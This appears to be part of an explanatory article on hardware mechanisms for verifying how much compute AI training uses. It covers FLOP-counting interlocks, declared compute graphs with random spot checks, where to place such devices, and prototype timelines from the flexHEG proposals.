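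For a matrix product, those sizes are enough to calculate the FLOPs. If the command specifies an 8,192 × 16,384 matrix and a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, the product takes 2 × 8,192 × 16,384 × 16,384, or 4.4 trillion, FLOPs. A command for two matrices with 128 rows and columns would be about the same length, but their product takes only 4.2 million FLOPs. A monitor that only counts bytes would miss this millionfold difference, which an interlock can detect by reading the commands.

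A short 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, proposes that all instructions pass through the guarantee processor before the accelerator can load them. The processor could then use a description of the planned operations to calculate a maximum FLOP count before they run.

Encryption can prevent an interlock from reading the commands sent to the accelerator. In confidential computing mode, the H100 and a protected program on the CPU encrypt the data they exchange over PCIe. The interlock would need the keys, or would have to receive the commands after the accelerator decrypts them. NVIDIA's current version of this mode also stops third-party devices from reading the accelerator's memory, and Petrie and Aarne say NVIDIA may have to change this restriction.

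Loops are a more basic difficulty, because a kernel may repeat a calculation until the data meets some condition, and no general method can work out from the code alone how many times every such program will repeat. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for ordinary AI work. It does matter for mixture-of-experts models, for example, because the router decides on the accelerator how many tokens each expert receives, so the CPU may send only the address where those sizes will later appear. An operator could exploit loops by sending a single command that keeps the accelerator multiplying by a matrix already in its memory all day, using a kernel that reads the number of repetitions from memory.

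The accelerator can also start work without a new command from the CPU. NVIDIA's software lets one kernel launch others, and lets the CPU send a long sequence of kernels once and replay it with a brief instruction. Some programs use a kernel that stays on the chip and takes tasks from a list in memory. An interlock could identify the kernels in a replayed sequence if it had stored the original, but it would need other evidence to count work that depends on values inside the accelerator.

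Petrie and Aarne suggest restricting what programs can do. If operators could use the hardware only through an approved software framework, that framework could leave out data-dependent loops. A mixture-of-experts model could still run if every expert had a fixed number of places for tokens and the program padded the empty ones. The count would then be easy to calculate, but the operator would waste some arithmetic and have to rewrite existing software.

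### Declared operations and spot checks

The interlock could require the operator's software to declare the operations, which would avoid having to deduce them from the code. Each declaration describes a basic operation on blocks of memory, such as multiplying two matrices or moving data to another accelerator. Together, the declarations form a compute graph, a record of how each block of data came from earlier ones.

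The software can declare the entire graph before the job begins or declare each operation as it happens. Declaring the graph in advance lets the interlock check the whole plan, and suits work that always follows the same path. Declaring operations as they happen also works for data-dependent loops and mixture-of-experts models, because the software records each operation after the program has chosen it.

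To check a declaration, the guarantee processor reads some of the inputs from the accelerator's memory and recalculates randomly chosen parts of the result. Each element of the 4.4-trillion-FLOP product takes about 33,000 FLOPs, so recalculating 100 elements would take less than a millionth of the original arithmetic. If 1% of the elements were false, 100 checks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and repeating the checks over ten such products would make detection almost certain.

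Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match the computing power of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors in a Blackwell chip, which is far more than these checks need. Reading the inputs is the larger burden. Checking a hundred elements requires up to 6.6 MB of matrix data, and an H100 averaging 400 TFLOP/s would complete about 90 such products a second. The processor would therefore read up to 0.6 GB/s, around 1% of what PCIe can carry in one direction. It would also have to read the data before the program overwrites it and reproduce the accelerator's rounding.

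These checks are well suited to verifying how much compute went into a particular model, which is the quantity the laws use. If the declared operations lead correctly from random starting weights to the finished model, undeclared work cannot have changed the weights. It could still have influenced the run indirectly, for example by helping the operator choose the settings. The checks are less useful for counting everything an accelerator executed, because it could return all the correct results and do unrelated work in between.

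Storing the graph is difficult in a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that each kernel adds 1 KB to the record. The full record for a million accelerators would then grow by 10 GB every second, more than a solid-state drive can write. The matrix products in the example would by themselves make that rate about nine times as high. The FLOP log avoids this problem because each interlock can count its own operations, discard the details and pass on only the totals.

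### At the network card, on the board or on the chip

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for an outside developer to build an interlock. Data-centre owners can already replace these cards with their own, as Amazon does in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. The table compares this location with a separate chip on the accelerator's board and a block inside the compute chip.

| | Network card | Separate chip on the board | Inside the compute chip |
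|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic it can monitor | Network only | All links, if it relays them | All links |
| Commands from the CPU | Not on its path | Readable unless encrypted | Readable after decryption |
| Performance counters | Reported by the accelerator | Reported by the accelerator | Direct access possible |
| Outside help needed | Data-centre owner or card maker | Accelerator manufacturer | Chip designer |
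| Main weakness | Misses NVLink | Must carry very heavy traffic | Hard for outsiders to inspect |

A network card misses NVLink traffic, so it can't keep a separate log for each GPU in a rack. The verifier would have to seal the whole rack and treat it as one source. The card also misses commands from the CPU, so it would rely on declarations and on reading the accelerator's memory over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne warn that these readings pass through several other components, so a sophisticated operator might falsify them.

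A separate chip on the board could avoid both gaps, but it would have to relay about 1,000 GB/s on an H100, while current network cards handle around 100 GB/s. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of 3% of the H100's computing power, and encrypting the PCIe traffic another 0.5%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question.

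The board's management module would be easier to replace and already has access to power readings. But it is not on the main data path, so it couldn't guarantee that the log was complete.

A block inside the compute chip would be the hardest to bypass and could access the counters directly. NVIDIA's GPUs already contain 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which might run the necessary code after a firmware update. But NVIDIA would have to write or approve that update, and other parties would struggle to confirm what a proprietary chip was doing.

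New hardware built into the accelerator would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier AI development. A version that fits existing machines might be ready in two to four years if it is easy to integrate.

### Prototypes and later designs

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In the month the memo came out, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. Such a device could provide evidence for a local count, but it does not test the interlock or the log.

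In the 2024 report's design, accelerators would pass on "receipts" for the computation behind each result, and Petrie and colleagues listed double counting as an unsolved problem. The 2025 design solves this problem for FLOP totals by giving every source its own entry. Recording and checking the full compute graph still needs research, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take about 24 person-years, including work on tools to translate existing kernels.

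*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moves the control into the accelerator chip, with thousands of independent security blocks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, each block would hold a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Ten thousand blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100. The blocks could limit how much work a chip does, but a verifier would still need something like the FLOP log to add up the work that went into one model.

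That April 2026 assessment puts on-chip compute metering in the category "requires R&D", citing an earlier finding that functional prototypes were lacking. It also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that reaching widespread use would take another four years.

Some newer proposals avoid the guarantee processor. Cankaya and colleagues put their taps at the edge of the data centre partly because it is hard to build a processor that both sides trust. They cite a 2026 survey that found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A flaw hidden in the hardware also could not be patched later.

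Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. An enclosure could also contain three processors from different manufacturers that all run the same checks and accept the majority result. One compromised processor could not change the FLOP log by itself. But if all three took the local count from the accelerator's own counters, they would still depend on the same count.
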